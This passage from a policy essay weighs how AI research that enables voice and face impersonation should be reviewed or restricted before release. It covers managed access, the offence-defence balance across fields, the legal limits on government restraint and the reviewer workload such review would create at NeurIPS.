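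They recommend setting up the institutions that restrictions would require, but do not say which research should face which restriction. They want a shared vocabulary, maps of the risks drawn up with specialists in fields such as disinformation, and regular workshops on release. They also want funders to pay for expert evaluation of research proposals and for proper vetting systems. In 2019, researchers who restricted access to a model often checked applicants by looking them up on Google.

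Four papers from 2026 show how differently teams still decide:

- The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a voice-cloning model with public weights. It urges anyone building a product to consider watermarks and consent checks.
- *AsymTalker* (2026) describes a system that animates faces. Its developers provided code for reviewers and held back their large dataset until they had checked it for licensing, privacy and safety problems. Their terms of use forbid impersonation.
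- The team behind *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how software understands conversations, says its code can be public but gives its cloned speech only to approved researchers, who must state their identity, institution and purpose. The team can withdraw access.
- *Alania-2* (2026) presents a Turkish voice-cloning service without releasing the weights. Customers who want a high-quality clone must supply a live reading by the speaker. For an instant clone, they only have to state that the speaker agreed.

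Each team wrote its own rules, but an outside reviewer could test every voice model the same way, by trying to clone a consenting tester's voice from an ordinary recording without completing any consent step. The instant clones in *Alania-2* would fail, since the developers acknowledge that the user's word is the only safeguard against misuse.

Reviewing models instead of papers lets reviewers measure what a model does rather than predict it, and can reach companies that never publish papers. It cannot prevent a skilled reader from rebuilding a model from its published description, as a student did with Google's voice system. It also needs a body that can require it, such as a legislature or a large hosting site. The EU has moved in this direction. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that its AI Act includes duties for general-purpose models, even openly available ones. *AI Scientists as Engines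 of Discovery* (2026) mentions the widespread debate over whether the Act might restrict open-source publication.

### Why the balance differs by field

Any of these reviewers would have to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the answer depends on the field, and that AI researchers have too readily borrowed their answer from computer security. During the debate over GPT-2, for example, Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that there were dangers but cited computer security to argue that these dangers were a reason for openness.

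Publication helps attackers if they would not otherwise get the knowledge and can understand and apply it. Some attackers read journals. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, though no attack took place. Publication helps defenders if they do not already know of the danger, a good defence exists, and they can get it to the people who need it. The comparison below mostly uses Shevlane and Dafoe's examples.

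| What researchers publish | Can defenders repair the weakness? | How the repair spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by replacing the lock system | One building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against | Vaccination or treatment, if there is any |
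| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb exists | It cannot |
| How to clone a voice | Only by changing how people identify callers | One bank or family at a time |

When a computer security researcher published the master-key method in 2003, he followed the customs of his own field. Locksmiths, who could not fix locks by sending out an update, called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect digital systems to be the easiest to repair and physical and social systems to be much harder. Because AI often imitates people, its misuse tends to exploit social habits. They tentatively conclude that publication will help attackers more than defenders in a significant share of AI cases. They rely on reasoning and examples and do not measure that share. They also leave out the other benefits of publishing, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could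 still be worth publishing.

A single rule for all research that could enable impersonation would be wrong for some of it. A master face that fools Amazon's matcher resembles a software flaw, which can be patched, while the small fingerprint sensors in old phones are more like locks, which have to be replaced. A committee should therefore consider which system a forgery would fool before deciding what to withhold.

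### Objections to judging one paper at a time

Harmless research can combine into something harmful, as LoRA did with public image models. The best reply to this objection is to put checks where the pieces come together. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends combining safeguards on AI models with checks on the customers who order DNA and on the sequences they request. For a cloned voice, the nearest equivalents are checks by the cloning service, the site that hosts the weights and the bank that handles the payment. People who combine the pieces on their own computers would avoid the first two, but a fraudster would still need a bank to move the victim's money. The objection is therefore strong against a system that reviews only papers, but weaker if the system also checks products.

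Reviewing papers one at a time can also miss progress that comes in small steps. Suppose voice cloning needs 60 seconds of speech, and each new paper reduces this by 20%. After nine papers it needs about eight seconds, but each reviewer has seen only a modest improvement. A fixed threshold would help, such as requiring review of every model that can copy a voice from less than ten seconds of speech. The ninth paper would then trigger a review. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers may need to assess a whole line of work instead of a single paper.

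A threshold has drawbacks, though. Someone has to choose the number, and researchers may stop just short of it. Once a model above the threshold is public, reviewing the hundredth similar model achieves little. The Partnership on AI would let researchers who make small advances cite an earlier discussion of the risks. But it recognises that a small advance can make a harmful use practical for the first time, and would leave those cases to the separate panel.

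### Other teams, defenders and small laboratories

The most common objection is that if one team holds back, another will publish. Shevlane and Dafoe respond by proposing a rule for the whole field, which works only if most of the field follows it. Compulsory review makes that more likely, but it cannot bind a laboratory abroad or an anonymous programmer. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Most telephone fraudsters cannot build their own voice model, even though a government may be able to.

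A careful team would lose less if it delayed publication only until a particular event, as Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest. For example, it could withhold its weights until someone else released a comparable model. This would have gained little time for VALL-E, but it would work better for a technique that only two or three laboratories could reproduce. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the case, and a reviewer could check what the public can already download.

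Defenders may need the withheld knowledge too. People who build detectors want samples of forged speech, and *HEAR Who Said What* shows that a team can supply cloned audio to approved researchers without releasing it publicly. Publishing a detector can also help forgers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with GROVER, a model that writes news articles, in which filtering its articles with a detector left a set that was harder to detect. A voice fraudster could do the same with a public detector. If the detector catches 95% of cloned clips and its errors are independent, someone who makes 20 clips has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰).

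Compulsory review could also favour large laboratories. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that little-known teams would struggle to comply with strict rules. Some large organisations are already equipped for review. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists ethics bodies at Microsoft Research since 2013 and Google DeepMind since 2019. Managed access can also exclude independent researchers, who have no institution to name on the access request form. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention the further danger that restrictions would leave a few groups in control of how the technology develops.

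Supporters of compulsory review reply that outside bodies could run a standard process for everyone. Companies already withhold models on their own authority, so a fair procedure might lead to more openness. It would also force companies to give reasons for withholding a model. The Partnership on AI observes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or to protect a trade secret.

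The burden on a small team depends on how the review is designed. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* asked for a one-page Ethics and Society Review (ESR) statement with an application for up to $75,000, which is a small burden. But reviews tied to grants miss companies that spend their own money. Reviewing models before release could cover both companies and universities if a public body paid for the testing.

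Review itself can do harm. According to the Partnership on AI, it might give researchers a false sense of security, and a published list of possible misuses could guide criminals. Authors could give such a list only to the reviewers. The false sense of security is harder to avoid, especially because reviewers often disagree about which papers are risky.

### What governments may restrain

American law leaves little room for a government committee that could forbid publication. The National Academies cite a Reagan administration directive, NSDD-189, under which researchers may openly release unclassified work unless a statute restricts it. Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, relied on it in 2005 after the dispute over the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. He wrote that officials could advise, but "they can't order the nonpublication of a paper" merely because they considered it sensitive.

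A president could replace that directive, but not the Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. But in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case only after similar material had appeared elsewhere. Fraud with cloned voices is serious, but it is a much weaker reason for a ban than the spread of nuclear weapons.

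Computer code is a harder case because it both expresses ideas and does things. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Whether model weights are protected is even less certain, since nobody reads them to learn an idea. A rule about what a commercial product may do is probably easier to defend than a ban on a paper, but companies contest such rules too, as xAI has done by suing over Minnesota's ban on "nudify" technology.

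These limits apply to the government, so a private university, journal or conference can refuse work that a public official could not suppress. The government also has more freedom to attach conditions to its grants than to forbid research, and the 2026 policy on risky biology relies on that freedom.

Export law can push researchers towards full publication because US export rules, as with published biology, generally do not cover unclassified technology and software that is already public, with some exceptions for encryption. A system of managed access would therefore need a clear exemption or a quick licence. Otherwise, researchers who restrict access to their models would face more paperwork than those who publish them openly. Models that stay on a company's servers are not covered by the exclusion for published work, and the government was able to use export controls against Anthropic's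 models.

In Europe, the Dutch government demanded an export licence for an H5N1 manuscript, although the courts never finally settled whether it could. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out, however, that the German and Austrian constitutions expressly protect freedom of research. A compulsory review there would have to justify each restriction against that right.

### How much work review would take

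Conferences have too few experienced reviewers already, so a compulsory system also has to be affordable. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, and 20,518 people reviewed them. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.2% of main-track papers for ethics review. (The 3.8% given earlier for that year includes the datasets track.) At the same rate, the 2025 total would be

21,575 × 0.032 ≈ 690 papers

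and, with two reviews for each paper, about 1,380 reviews. That is more than four times as many papers as the proposals Stanford's ESR handled in its first five years.

This estimate assumes that reviewers use the flag as they did in 2023, that two people read every flagged paper, and that nobody reads a revised version. The first assumption is the weakest, because the flagging rate rose to 5.5% across both tracks in 2024. The table compares the estimate with narrower and wider systems, assuming that all 641 ethics reviewers recruited in 2025 were available.

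| Papers reviewed | Number | Reviews at two each | Reviews per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for harmful applications | 105 | 210 | 0.3 |
| All flagged papers | 690 | 1,380 | 2.2 |
| All papers that deserve a flag | 2,300 | 4,600 | 7.2 |
| Every submission | 21,575 | 43,150 | 67 |

The first row assumes that harmful applications account for about 15% of flagged papers, as in 2023. The third row uses the rough result of the 2021 experiment, in which perhaps a third of flags were mistaken and each committee flagged about one in five of the papers that deserved it. The first and third rows are therefore much less certain than the second.

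If each volunteer reviewed five papers, the limit in 2026, NeurIPS would need 276 people to review all flagged papers, 920 to review all those that deserve review, and 8,630 to review every submission. The last figure is more than 13 times the number it recruited, so specialist review of every paper is unrealistic for a conference. Compulsory review of only face, voice and fingerprint generators is much more manageable.

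Reading a paper is also quicker than testing a model. If a specialist needed two working days to test each model, testing all 105 would take 210 days, or about one person's working year. A conference of this size could easily pay for that. Getting the models would be harder, because NeurIPS would have to start requiring authors to give the tester access.
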